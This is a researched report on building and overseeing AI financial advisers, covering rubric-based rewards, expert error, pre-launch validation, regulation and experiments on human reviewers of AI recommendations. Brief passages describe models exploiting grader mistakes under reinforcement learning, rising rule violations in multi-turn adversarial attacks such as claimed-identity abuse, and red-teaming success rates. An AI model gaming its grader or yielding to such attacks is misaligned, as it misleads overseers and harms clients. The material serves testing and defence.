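### Who should write the reward

None of these finance studies trains the same model separately on expert judgments and on machine-made ones. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) did so in medicine, in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained a small model on about 3,500 health questions, then used physician-written rubrics to mark its answers to 1,000 others.

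| Training method | Test score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Reward from an overall mark out of 10 | 23.9% |
| Reward from an overall mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Reward from machine-written rubrics | 32.0% |
| Reward from physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Reward from machine-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Physicians' rubrics led to a score of 34.8%, which was 2.8 points higher than the score from rubrics that a language model wrote unaided. When the same model had a reference answer for each question, its rubrics led to a score of 35.9%, so experts may help as much by providing a good answer as by writing the whole rubric. The researchers give no margins of error, and the 1.1-point difference is too small to favor either method. In a similar run, rubrics that the stronger GPT-4o wrote unaided led to a score of 34.2%, which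 suggests that the physicians' advantage may shrink as the models that write rubrics improve.

Imitation may have scored low because the human-written answers in this benchmark do not score highly on its own expert rubrics, as Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubricon*. A model that copied those answers perfectly would have scored no higher. People may think of more requirements when they list what a good answer needs than when they write one. If this is true of planners, a firm should check their sample answers against their own rubric before training a model on them.

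Experts may be most useful for anticipating a model's mistakes. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the machine-written criteria about errors to avoid, the score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that predicting the worst errors takes human experience, but they did not test error criteria written by physicians.

Later studies confirm that the choice of rubric affects training, but they don't establish how much it helps to have experts write the rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues trained one model with their own machine-written rubrics and another with rubrics from a rival automatic method, and the first scored 4.5% higher on health questions. They did not train a model with expert rubrics. On finance and law questions, their rubrics' rankings of answers had an average correlation of only 0.52 with the rankings from expert rubrics, even though the language model had seen an expert's reasoning for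 each question. They recommend that experts always review such rubrics. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training with rubrics from GPT-5 or Gemini gave the best results on at least four of six tests, in a comparison that included the benchmarks' own marking criteria.

Bansal and colleagues at the fund manager Vanguard measured how much a small amount of expert time could improve a model that rewrites search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria. A model trained only on whether its searches found the answer had it in the top three results 71.9% of the time, the same as searching with the user's original question. Adding the rubric to the reward raised this to 74.0%. The test used general-knowledge questions, and the rubric also added another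 language model's judgment to the reward. A non-expert might have written similar criteria, since they include keeping the user's meaning and important names, but the researchers did not test a non-expert's list.

Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, trained a small model on 1,000 tasks, mostly business writing and scheduling, using rubrics written by experts. After training, the model met 15.5 percentage points more of the criteria on new tasks and improved on two outside tests by 8.4 and 10.1 points. Training with the rubrics worked, but the study doesn't show that experts had to write them. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells this kind of data.

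Their rubric writers do two things that an advice firm could copy. Before writing any criteria, they restate what the user wants and why. For the 58-year-old, that would turn "where should I invest?" into "how can I afford to retire at 67?", which makes the debt relevant. They also edit a sample answer so that its result on one criterion should change from pass to fail, or the reverse, and check that the automated grader's verdict changes too. This check matters more in training than in testing, because reinforcement learning tends to produce models that exploit a grader's mistakes.

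A firm needs planners for only part of the reward. Chen and colleagues describe research in which exact checks for questions with one right answer and rubrics for open questions worked better together than either did alone. A program could check a plan's arithmetic, while planners write the criteria for whether the plan suits the client.

To measure the planners' contribution, a firm could train three copies of the same model on the same client questions, one with planners' criteria, one with a language model's criteria, and one with the language model's criteria after planners had edited them. Planners who had no part in the training could then judge the advice without knowing which copy had produced it.

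### When the experts are wrong

All of this assumes that the experts know what good advice is. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) gives a reason to doubt that. In a large sample of Canadian advisers and their clients, the advisers typically invested their own money just as they advised clients to. They traded often, chased recent returns, preferred expensive actively managed funds and diversified too little. Their net returns were −3% a year, similar to their clients'. They kept investing this way after leaving the industry, when they no longer had clients to persuade.

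Advisers can also make clients' existing mistakes worse. In *The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012), trained auditors posed as clients and brought advisers portfolios that chased past returns, held a lot of one company's stock, or held well-diversified, low-cost index funds. The advisers generally failed to correct the clients' biases. They encouraged clients to chase returns and recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even to those who already held the index funds.

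A firm can reduce conflicts of interest by paying planners a flat fee to label training data. The flat fee won't correct mistakes that planners make sincerely, and the Canadian advisers' own portfolios suggest that many mistakes are sincere. If a planner gave five points to any answer that recommended a fund with a strong recent record, reinforcement learning would push the AI toward such funds for every client. Bansal and colleagues warn that a small group's blind spots can spread through a trained system in this way.

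An adviser who chooses expensive funds may still know that a client should clear a 24% debt before investing, so these studies don't show that planners judge every question poorly. The Canadian and audit studies also describe ordinary advisers, whereas a firm can select the people who label its data. The risk is greatest for fund choice, fees and trading, where many professionals share bad habits.

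One remedy is to use several experts. An earlier draft of the Canadian study, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2016), reports that differences in advisers' beliefs cause substantial variation in the quality and cost of their advice. According to the introduction to Linnainmaa's research in an interview for Rational Reminder's *Episode 278*, an adviser's own portfolio affects clients' portfolios more than the clients' characteristics do. A model trained on one adviser's recommendations could therefore learn that person's tastes instead of how to fit advice to a client. If three planners each make the wrong choice on 20% of answer pairs, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong on only about 10%. Voting won't correct a mistaken belief that all three share, such as a belief in chasing returns.

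Written standards can expose a mistake that planners share, because others can challenge a criterion such as "recommends an actively managed fund". A planner's choice between two answers doesn't record the reason for it. The firm can ask researchers, or planners with a different background, to compare each criterion with evidence on fees, diversification and returns. Correcting a bad criterion and retraining the model is easier than finding every preference that reflected the same belief.

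Outcome data can show when experts and graders agree on bad advice, as the Intuit audit may have. But a business's profit is a much clearer target than a household's welfare. A 58-year-old who put everything into stocks just before a good decade would look well advised, even though the plan could have ruined their retirement. Firms can get earlier evidence that depends less on the market by recording whether clients cleared expensive debts, missed payments or paid high fees. They would still need a fair comparison group, since people who follow advice to pay off their credit cards may have been more likely to do so anyway.

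## Independent validation and adversarial testing before launch

The people who write an AI adviser's tests, mark its answers and train it usually want it to succeed, so independent validation gives the release decision to others. Developers mainly check that the software follows its specification, while validators also check that the specification describes the right product.

### A portfolio recommender under validation

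A firm plans to launch a rule-based robo-adviser that also projects the value of a client's portfolio at retirement. For a 58-year-old client, it recommends 45% stocks and 55% bonds.

The validator starts with the tool's purpose. The developers' document describes a tool for money the client has already decided to invest, but the firm's website invites people to ask what to do with their savings. It will therefore attract people with credit card debt at 24% interest, whom the developers did not have in mind. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) similarly warns banks that a sound model with accurate results can still be risky if they misapply it.

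Next come the assumptions. The developers estimated the portfolio's risk, meaning the typical spread of its yearly returns, with the standard formula

risk = √(a² + b² + 2ρab)

Here a is the share in stocks times the spread of stock returns, b is the same for bonds, and ρ is their correlation. The developers assumed a spread of 16% for stocks and 7% for bonds, and a correlation of −0.2, which means bonds tend to rise a little when stocks fall. That gives a risk of 7.5%. But stocks and bonds fell together in 2022, so the validator tries a correlation of +0.6 and gets 10%. If returns average 5% and follow a bell curve, then in about one year in 44 this client would lose roughly £4,000 or more of a £40,000 investment on the first assumption, and £6,000 or more on the second. Nobody knows which correlation the next nine years will bring, so the validator wants to check that the portfolio suits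 the client in both cases.

To check the calculations, the validator writes a second calculator from the product documents, runs both calculators on several thousand invented clients, and investigates every difference of more than a pound. This test would expose the faulty fee formula immediately. A validator who read the developers' code first might well copy the mistake.

The tool also needs testing on client profiles the developers have never seen, because developers adjust a system until it handles their own test cases. Many of these clients have no single correct portfolio, but the validator can still find faults by changing one detail about a client and comparing the recommendations. A different name should make no difference. Moving retirement from nine years away to two should not raise the share in stocks, and adding £10,000 of card debt should not raise the amount invested.

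The validator then tests the tool under extreme market conditions. If stocks fell by 40% and bonds by 10%, a client with 45% of a £40,000 portfolio in stocks and the rest in bonds would lose 23.5%, or £9,400. A client of 59 has eight years to save more or wait for a recovery, while a client of 66 has one. If the tool recommends 45% in stocks to both, the validator should ask the developers to justify it. If the tool uses a language model, the validator would also write messages like those clients might send during a crash, such as a demand to sell everything tonight.

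The findings may support a limited launch. Suppose that in a test on 10,000 invented clients, the tool gives harmful recommendations to 100, including 60 of the 1,200 clients with expensive debt. If the firm sends everyone with such debt to a human planner, the tool gives harmful recommendations to 40 of the remaining 8,800 clients, and its rate falls from 1% to 0.45%. The planners have to see 12% of clients, but the firm can launch while the developers add questions about debt.

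The firm should judge the 0.45% against a standard it set before the test, because any result can look acceptable once the firm has committed to a launch. If the tool misses the standard, the validator refuses release and lists the faults that block it. After the developers make repairs, the validator repeats all the tests, including the ones the tool passed, because a repair can break something else.

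### US bank guidance after SR 11-7

Banks have the longest experience with independent validation. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It introduced "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed.

The two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The new Federal Reserve text keeps effective challenge and names three conditions for it: expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organization to bring about changes. It also divides validation into examining the model's design, comparing its results with actual outcomes, and continuing to monitor it.

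The new text is looser in other ways. The 2011 guidance called for a review of every model at least once a year, while the 2026 guidance lets the timing depend on the model. Validation "generally" comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent business need can use a model before validating it if the bank limits or closely monitors its use until then. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say they will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but can still act if poorly managed models lead to unsafe practices or violations of law.

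For AI advisers, the guidance's definition of a model matters more than any of this. It covers a statistical model that predicts missed loan payments, and probably a rule-based robo-adviser if financial theory shaped its portfolios. It doesn't cover simple arithmetic, so a standalone fee calculator might be exempt. The guidance also excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which can take actions by itself, because the regulators consider both new and fast-changing. It therefore leaves out the least predictable advisers a bank could use. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, objects that bankers must now work out many of the risks of AI on their own. The regulators planned to ask the public for information about these systems, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice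 that accompanied the guidance.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its bank examiners. The framework covers all AI, which the Trump administration calls "Super Intelligence". The OCC (2026) ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure, not to how advanced the technology is. A simple rule-based program that can start transactions may therefore need stricter controls than a sophisticated language model that only drafts internal documents.

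According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework also distinguishes two kinds of human involvement. The OCC uses "human in the loop" only for a person who reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, which is recommendation review. A "human on the loop" monitors the system and can step in. The choice can depend on the consequences, whether the bank can reverse a mistake, and the number of cases. Morrison Foerster notes that the framework sets no enforceable requirements.

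Neither document requires a US bank to validate a language-model adviser before launch or to have a person check each recommendation, although ordinary laws on advice and lending still apply. The SEC regulates investment advisers outside banks. In 2017 guidance for robo-advisers, SEC staff suggested that firms consider written procedures for testing their code before use and periodically afterwards.

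### Duties to test and duties to review

Other regulators differ mainly on whether a person must see each recommendation.

In 2016, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission published Regulatory Guide 255 on digital advice. Under the guide, a firm should have at least one person who understands the algorithms, a documented plan for testing them, and a way to suspend the advice if someone discovers an error. After launch, the firm needs enough staff and technology to review the advice in good time. The guide does not call for a person to approve each recommendation, which would defeat the purpose of an automated service.

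Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) goes further in its circular on language models, which was issued and took effect on 12 November 2024. The circular treats investment advice as a high-risk use. Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024) lists four requirements for high-risk uses: the firm must validate the model, have a person review its output before it reaches the user, test whether differently worded prompts change the answers, and tell users about the AI. Freshfields' *Hong Kong financial regulators issue rules on the use of AI* separates the duty to validate and test the complete system before deployment from the duty to review its output, so a firm cannot satisfy one by doing the other.

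A person can hardly read every reply from a chatbot that answers clients within seconds before it is sent. The SFC allows some flexibility on the human review requirement case by case, according to A&O Shearman's *Hong Kong SFC issues circular on the use of generative AI*, which also advises firms to discuss high-risk plans with the regulator early. Review is harder still for agents that take many steps before they produce anything a client can see. On 2 November 2026 the SFC's chief executive, Julia Leung, said that it was impractical for people to review every intermediate step, as reported in 金融界's *梁凤仪：香港金融中介机构应用AI规模及速度日渐提升 将按情况就代理型AI的采用提供额外指引* (2026). Leung suggested giving agents more freedom first in back-office work that a firm can undo, with stricter safeguards for investment advice, portfolio decisions and trades. The SFC plans principles-based guidance that keeps people accountable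 throughout the process, according to Srinivasan's *SFC to issue new guidance for agentic AI on rising tech adoption* (2026).

Britain's FCA has relied on its existing rules about suitable advice and good customer outcomes rather than writing separate ones for AI. Its live testing programme lets a firm try a system on real customers with support from the regulator and its technical partner. Taking part is voluntary, and the firm stays responsible for any harm. Such a test is a small launch, which limits how many customers a fault can harm. If a system fails 1% of customers, a trial with 500 people harms about five, while a full launch to 100,000 would harm about 1,000. But a trial that small can miss rare faults, so the validator still needs to search for them.

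Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies only to "high-risk" systems, which in finance are those that assess individuals' creditworthiness and those that assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance. This includes software that scores the 58-year-old's application for a loan to consolidate the card debt. Software that recommends funds is not included, but the EU's suitability rules for investment advice still apply to it.

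Article 14 also applies mostly to designers, who must build the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Lenders that use the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The article does not require a person to approve each credit decision. Article 9 requires testing before release, against measures chosen in advance. The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a lender has to check which date now applies.

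| | Test before launch? | Person checks each recommendation? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance, April 2026 | Generally, for the models it covers | No | Not enforceable; excludes language models |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | Depends on the consequences | Depends on the consequences | Not enforceable; written for examiners |
| Australia, Regulatory Guide 255 | Yes | No, but the firm reviews its advice | Guidance on a licensed firm's duties |
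| Hong Kong circular | Yes | Yes, with some flexibility | Guidance on a licensed firm's duties |
| FCA live testing | Supervised trial with customers | No | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if high-risk | No, but a person must be able to intervene | Law; covers credit scoring, not fund advice |

### Adversarial tests of financial models

Adversarial testers try to get the system to break a rule, reveal private information or recommend something harmful, whereas most client tests are designed for a cooperative client.

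*Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (Ding, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) combines both approaches in CNFinBench, a set of 29 financial tasks used to test 22 language models. It contains 11,947 single questions and 321 hostile conversations of four turns each. Some tasks, such as analyzing loan applications or answering professional exam questions, measure expertise. Others measure whether a model can plan and carry out a job with software tools, and the rest measure whether it recognizes the rules and follows them.

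Language models drafted 70% of the questions. Senior financial experts wrote the other 30%, focusing on complicated business processes and high-risk security cases. Three language models then tried each question twice, and the researchers removed the questions that all three could answer. The remaining questions are harder than the average client's, so the scores are a poor estimate of how often an adviser would fail in ordinary use.

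Other language models graded the answers with a rubric for each task. For the hostile conversations, Ding and colleagues used a score that deducts more for serious violations and tracks whether the model's behavior gets worse from one turn to the next. A pass-or-fail mark would not distinguish a single careless phrase from a complete failure to follow the rules.

The models did well on applied financial tasks but were weaker on the rules that govern those tasks. They scored 15.4 points lower when completing a whole chain of steps than when doing the steps separately. In the hostile conversations, the average number of violations rose by 159% in the second turn, and by 280% for attacks that abused a claimed identity or a normal business procedure.

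Part of these increases comes from the test's design, because the first turn mostly sets the scene and the attacking model applies pressure only from the second turn on. A rise of 159% means about 2.6 times as many violations, which could still be few if there were few to begin with. The safer conclusion is that one exchange is a poor test of whether a model will follow a rule. If a model had a 2% chance of breaking the rule on each turn, it would break it at least once in about 8% of four-turn conversations and 18% of ten-turn ones.

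Ordinary clients can apply the same pressure without meaning harm. The 58-year-old might ask about borrowing against the house to buy shares, be told that this is dangerous, and then reply that a brother-in-law did it and retired early. All the advisers that Gong and colleagues tested passed the compliance gate, but the simulated investors were modelled on real customers, not on people trying to break the system. A validator needs both kinds of client, as well as some who keep asking after being told no.

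### Specialist testers and automated ones

CNFinBench used a language model as the attacker, which let it run the same attacks on 22 models. A firm might reasonably ask whether it still needs human specialists.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people to defeat language models in 30 online security challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, but only about 5% of the participants used automation, and they may have been more skilled. The challenges also had a defined goal, such as extracting a secret, so a program could check whether an attack had succeeded. There is often no such check for bad financial advice. A program can detect that an adviser guaranteed a return, but it may miss that a sensible-looking plan leaves a client unable to pay a tax bill in January.

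Weighting faults by severity instead of counting them can reverse the ranking of automated testers and human specialists. If an automated tester finds 60 faults that would each cost a client £100, and a specialist finds nine such faults and one that would cost a client £50,000, the software finds six times as many faults, but the specialist's findings represent £50,900 in potential losses against the software's £6,000. A fair comparison in finance would give both the same system and budget, remove duplicate findings, and have financial planners judge the potential harm of each fault without knowing who found it.

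Using both also lets a firm estimate how many faults remain. Biologists count fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If the first team finds A faults, the second finds B, and C appear on both lists, the estimated total is

A × B / C

With 60 faults found by the software, 20 by the specialists and 10 by both, the estimated total is about 120. Together they found 70 different faults, so about 50 are still hidden. The formula assumes that all faults are equally easy to find and that the two searches are independent. The estimate will be too low if both searches mostly find the obvious faults, which makes the overlap large, and too high if the specialists deliberately look for faults the software can't find, which makes it small. The estimate is still more informative than the number of faults found, which grows with effort and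 doesn't show when to stop.

### Evidence on whether validation works

Most of the evidence about validation comes from banks, and it is less reassuring than the regulators' reliance on it might suggest.

In January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 was issued, JPMorgan's model reviewers approved a new way of estimating how much one of the bank's trading offices could lose in a day. The new model roughly halved the estimate. A year later, the bank's own task force reported that the model relied on someone copying figures between spreadsheets by hand. One formula also divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably made the market look half as volatile as it was. The task force found that pressure from the trading office for quick approval may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook flaws. The trades eventually lost more than $6 billion. The reviewers' formal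 independence was not enough to ensure a sound validation, but a better one could have worked, since a separate recalculation would probably have exposed the formula error.

Approval by an outside regulator has not solved the problem either. In *Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German banks after new rules let them use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. Supervisors had to approve the models first, but the banks still systematically understated their risks, and did so more when they had more to gain. The study covers business loans and does not compare approved models with similar unchecked ones, so it cannot show how much worse the models would have been without approval.

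Both cases suggest that a validator's authority matters as much as skill. If a validator finds 80% of serious faults but managers act on only half of the findings, the firm repairs 40% of the faults. If a validator finds 60% and managers act on 90% of the findings, the firm repairs 54%. Under the 2026 US guidance, the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review, not on the organizational chart. This is sensible for a small bank that can't afford a separate department, but it also makes it easier for a validator to report to the person who wants the launch. A firm can reduce the pressure on the validator by having them report to the board's risk committee and by recording each time a manager overrules a finding.

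A better study would plant known faults in several versions of an AI adviser and have validators examine some versions while developers alone check the others. Comparing the faults left in each group would show what the validators add.

### Updates and answers that change

Unlike the spreadsheet model that JPMorgan's reviewers approved, a language model may give different answers to the same inputs. Its supplier may also replace it a month after the validator approves it. Morrison Foerster reports that the OCC framework allows banks to adapt their validation to both problems but leaves the method to them.

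A validator who runs a test only once can easily miss a dangerous answer. If the AI adviser tells a 58-year-old to borrow against their house in 5% of runs, the validator needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once.

Repeating every test 59 times would be wasteful, though. Suppose an adviser fails half the time with one type of client, who makes up 10% of the total, and never fails with anyone else, so its overall failure rate is 5%. Testing 1,000 different clients once each estimates that rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. Testing 100 clients ten times each uses the same number of runs but gives a margin of 3.1 points, because the result depends heavily on how many of the 100 are the difficult type. To estimate the overall rate, a validator should therefore test as many different clients as possible, and repeat runs only for the few situations in which one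 bad answer could ruin a client financially.

An update can introduce new faults without changing the average score. The old and new versions might each pass 950 of 1,000 tests, but if the update fixed 30 failures and caused 30 others, 30 kinds of client who used to get good advice now get bad advice. The validator should compare the two versions client by client and read every case that went from pass to fail. With a language model, some of these changes will be due to chance, so the validator should first run the old version twice to see how many results change without an update.

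None of this helps if the firm doesn't know the model has changed. An outside supplier may withhold its code, data and methods, as bank guidance acknowledges, but the Federal Reserve in its guidance still expects the bank to understand the product and monitor its performance. An advice firm should require its supplier to keep a fixed version available and to give notice before withdrawing it. The firm should also rerun a small set of critical tests every day, including the request to borrow against the house, so that it notices an unannounced change before clients complain.

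## Controlled experiments on people who review each recommendation

Besides testing its AI adviser before launch, a firm can have a person check each recommendation before the client receives it. In experiments, researchers measure what that person adds by comparing the final decisions with those the AI would have made alone. Most of these experiments involve loans, because researchers can see which decisions were right once borrowers eventually repay or default.

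### Bankers with the final say

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to personal advice. The researchers worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in other people's personal loans. They trained a predictive model on about a million past loans, using seven facts about each, including the amount, the interest rate, and the borrower's income and job. Its predictions were correct for 73% of the loans held back for testing. The model recommended investing whenever the expected payoff was higher than that of keeping the money.

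In September 2021, 27 bankers each assessed ten loans from a set of 24 whose outcomes the researchers knew. For each loan, the banker rated the risk and recommended whether to invest, then saw the AI's risk rating and made a final recommendation. The bankers had the same seven facts as the AI. They did not see whether it recommended investing, because the researchers wanted them to think about the rating instead of copying an answer. The researchers chose two of each banker's recommendations at random and paid €10 for each correct one.

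The bankers agreed with the AI's recommendation in just under 60% of cases before seeing the rating and in 70% afterwards. Their final recommendations were right 3 percentage points less often than the AI's. If the bankers made no difference on average, a gap at least this large would appear in 23% of such experiments (p = 0.23).

This result leaves open whether the bankers were as accurate as the AI. The p-value implies that their true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 2. A bank that could tolerate a loss of 3 points but not 6 could not decide from this result whether to use review. To show that review does no serious harm, researchers would have to set the largest acceptable loss in advance and then show that no loss in the plausible range exceeds it. Narrowing the range from 5 points either side of the estimate to 2 would take about 170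 bankers. Even that range would not account for the choice of loans, and a different set of 24 might have given a different answer.

Average accuracy can also stay nearly the same when reviewers change many recommendations. With only two options, every departure from the AI either corrects a wrong recommendation or replaces a right one. The bankers made 270 recommendations and departed from the AI in about 81, for a net loss of about eight right answers, so they must have corrected about 36 wrong recommendations and replaced about 45 right ones. Their departures were right slightly less than half the time, which is unsurprising if they had no information that the AI lacked.

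Two of the loans show how bankers can both introduce and correct errors when they review AI recommendations. The AI recommended investing in a €5,000 loan to a care worker with an income of €25,000, and advised against a €30,000 loan to an engineer with an income of €97,200. Most bankers who saw each loan recommended the opposite. Both borrowers repaid, so these bankers were wrong about the care worker's loan and right about the engineer's.

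### Why customers followed the banker

In the second stage, 130 customers at two branches decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, received advice, and decided again. At least one in ten participants would receive the real outcome of one of their decisions. The researchers randomly assigned customers to be told that the advice came from an AI, from a banker working with an AI, or from a banker. The last two groups received the same advice, the recommendation the bankers had most often given in the first stage.

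For four of the loans, the AI and the bankers gave identical recommendations and risk ratings. Customers followed this advice in 79% of decisions when they knew a banker had worked with the AI, but in 68% when it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, the gap was 15.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points.

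The researchers found no clear difference between how much customers followed the joint advice and how much they followed advice from a banker alone. If customers had followed the joint advice because they thought two advisers were better than one, they should have followed it more. The researchers did find a gap of 21 points for riskier loans and 9 for safer ones, which suggests that a banker's involvement matters more when customers are unsure, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two gaps differ.

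In 2024, Yang and colleagues looked for the reason in an online experiment with 87 German speakers. Everyone received the same advice and read that it was right about 70% of the time, but participants followed it more often when a banker was involved (71% versus 65%). Beforehand, their average guess of an AI's accuracy was close to 70%, and their guess for a banker was lower, so a belief that bankers give better advice is unlikely to explain the difference.

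The researchers attribute the effect to emotional trust, a feeling of comfort in relying on the adviser. Among people unsure of their own decisions, a banker's involvement raised this trust, which accounted for about 4 points of the increase in following advice. It had no clear effect on people who were sure. This evidence is weaker than the evidence that customers followed the banker, because participants reported their trust only after deciding. The researchers also measured trust in the adviser's competence, but answers to the different questions were not very consistent with each other. On average, trust in competence rose about as much as emotional trust, though neither rise was large enough to rule out chance.

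If people follow a banker because they feel reassured, they may also follow a banker who is wrong. The 79% and 68% figures can't show whether they do, because the advice on all four loans turned out to be right. Suppose the same 11-point gap applies to wrong advice, and 1,000 clients receive recommendations that are right 70% of the time. With a banker involved, 77 more clients would follow right advice and 33 more would follow wrong advice. Clients as a group would be worse off with a banker than without one if following a wrong recommendation cost more than 2.3 times what following a right one gained, which could easily happen if the advice was to borrow against a home.

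The bank's customers did better financially with the banker. The researchers estimate that their payoffs rose by about 45%, but they used the logarithm of each payoff, which gives total losses great weight. If a default wiped out the full €100, the same estimate could come from just eight decisions in 100 switching from a total loss to keeping the money. That would raise the average payoff by about €8.

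A reviewer who approves every recommendation could still make clients more likely to follow the advice. An advice firm that saw more clients acting on recommendations might conclude that review was working, even though the recommendations were no better.

### Loan evaluators who improved on the AI

Reviewers did better at a microloan company in China. Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* (2025) varied how much the company's loan evaluators knew about applicants, whether they worked with an AI, and whether they saw its reasons. The smaller set had 12 facts, such as income and payment history. The larger set added about 60 more, including online shopping, phone use and the kinds of places an applicant visited. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025) gives the default rates with the larger set.

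| Who made the decision | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Evaluators alone | 10.6% |
| AI alone | 5.2% |
| Evaluators who saw the AI's advice and reasons | 3.1% |

The evaluators improved on the AI only when they had both the larger set of facts and the AI's reasons. Lu and Zhang think the combination made evaluators reconsider their first impressions, and report that they connected newly prominent facts with others they had overlooked. Having both also reduced a bias against women. The AI had relied heavily on online gaming, which is more common among men, as a sign of creditworthiness.

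A lower default rate is clearly better only if the lender still approves about as many people. Suppose an AI approves 500 loans and 26 borrowers default, a rate of 5.2%. If a reviewer turns down 100 of those applicants, including 14 who would have defaulted, the rate falls to 3%, but 86 people who would have repaid get no loan.

In *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), evaluators first decided alone, then saw an algorithm's recommendation and decided again. Some had limited information and others had much more, and some could see the algorithm's reasons. The study counted both right approvals and right denials, and the final decisions were better than either the evaluators' first decisions or the algorithm's recommendations.

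The improvement came from a few well-chosen overrides. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that the algorithm was already very accurate, so following it was usually sensible, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. The useful overrides came mostly when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other. For example, it might reject an applicant as too risky while listing a steady income and a perfect repayment record among its main reasons. Evaluators were more likely to disagree in such cases and to be right when they did.

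When evaluators weighed the facts differently from the algorithm, they disagreed with it more often, but the final decisions were no better. According to Lu, seeing the algorithm's reasons barely changed how often evaluators overrode it, but made them better at choosing when to do so.

However, Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, reports that showing reasons increased the benefit of working together when evaluators had a lot of information and reduced it when they had little. The German bankers had only seven facts and a bare risk rating, which may be why they did not improve on their AI, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

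### When explanations hide the error

A larger experiment by Britain's FCA shows how an explanation can make errors harder to see. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, asked 8,860 British adults to imagine applying for credit and to accept or challenge five decisions made with an algorithm's help. The participants were consumers, not trained reviewers, and earned money for right answers. Two decisions were correct. The other three were wrong rejections, each with a different cause:

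- The lender had entered a debt collection record that the applicant did not have.
- The algorithm considered only the applicant's debt collection record and ignored an income of £180,000 and low use of credit.
- The algorithm failed to consider an income of £280,000.

One group saw a list of all the data available to the algorithm, including data it had not used. Another saw only the factors the algorithm had used and how much each mattered. A third saw those factors, their sources, the average for past applicants and the exact rule behind the decision. A fourth group, not in the table, saw everything the third group did except the rule.

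| | All available data | Factors used | Factors, background and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the data error | 92% | 94% | 93% |
| Challenged the reliance on one factor | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the ignored income | 51% | 40% | 31% |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | 78% | 76% |

People who saw the rule were much worse at noticing that it was bad than people who saw only the data, yet they felt more confident. Belton and colleagues suggest that the explanation led them to check whether the algorithm had followed its rule instead of whether the rule made sense, but the experiment did not test this directly. People given the factors were 16 to 18 points better at naming the most important one, so they had evidently read the explanation.

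People like these would do considerable damage if they could reverse decisions, because they wrongly challenged about 6% of correct rejections. By the earlier break-even formula, they would improve accuracy only if at least 10.5% of rejections contained an error like the ignored income. With the rule displayed, the threshold would be about 16%. In practice, a consumer who challenges a rejection is only asking the lender to look again, so an unnecessary challenge does less damage than a reviewer's bad override.

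These results seem to conflict with those from the Chinese lender, where reasons helped. Reasons may help people who have plenty of other information and the experience to compare it with the reasons. The loan evaluators were professionals and had dozens of other facts. The British participants could also see the applicant's income, but the explanation drew attention to the factors the algorithm had used, which did not include income.

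If this is right, a planner reviewing advice for the 58-year-old should see the AI adviser's reasons alongside the whole client file, including facts the AI did not use. An explanation that the AI chose 45% stocks because of the client's age and risk score is accurate and easy to check, but it could lead the planner to confirm only those two facts and never ask about the credit cards.

Some reviewers may prefer not to see an AI's reasons. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders who used an AI's predictions of default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalized women or non-White borrowers, participants more often overrode its profit-maximizing recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided explanations less when the experiment described the explanations as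 purely financial, which suggests they did not want to learn something that might cost them money. A firm that pays reviewers by sales or volume could create the same incentive.

### Correcting bias in the AI or relying on reviewers

Only one large experiment comes close to comparing fixing an AI during development with having people oversee it afterwards. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some had a generic AI that discriminated, and others had one built to be fair. The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination.

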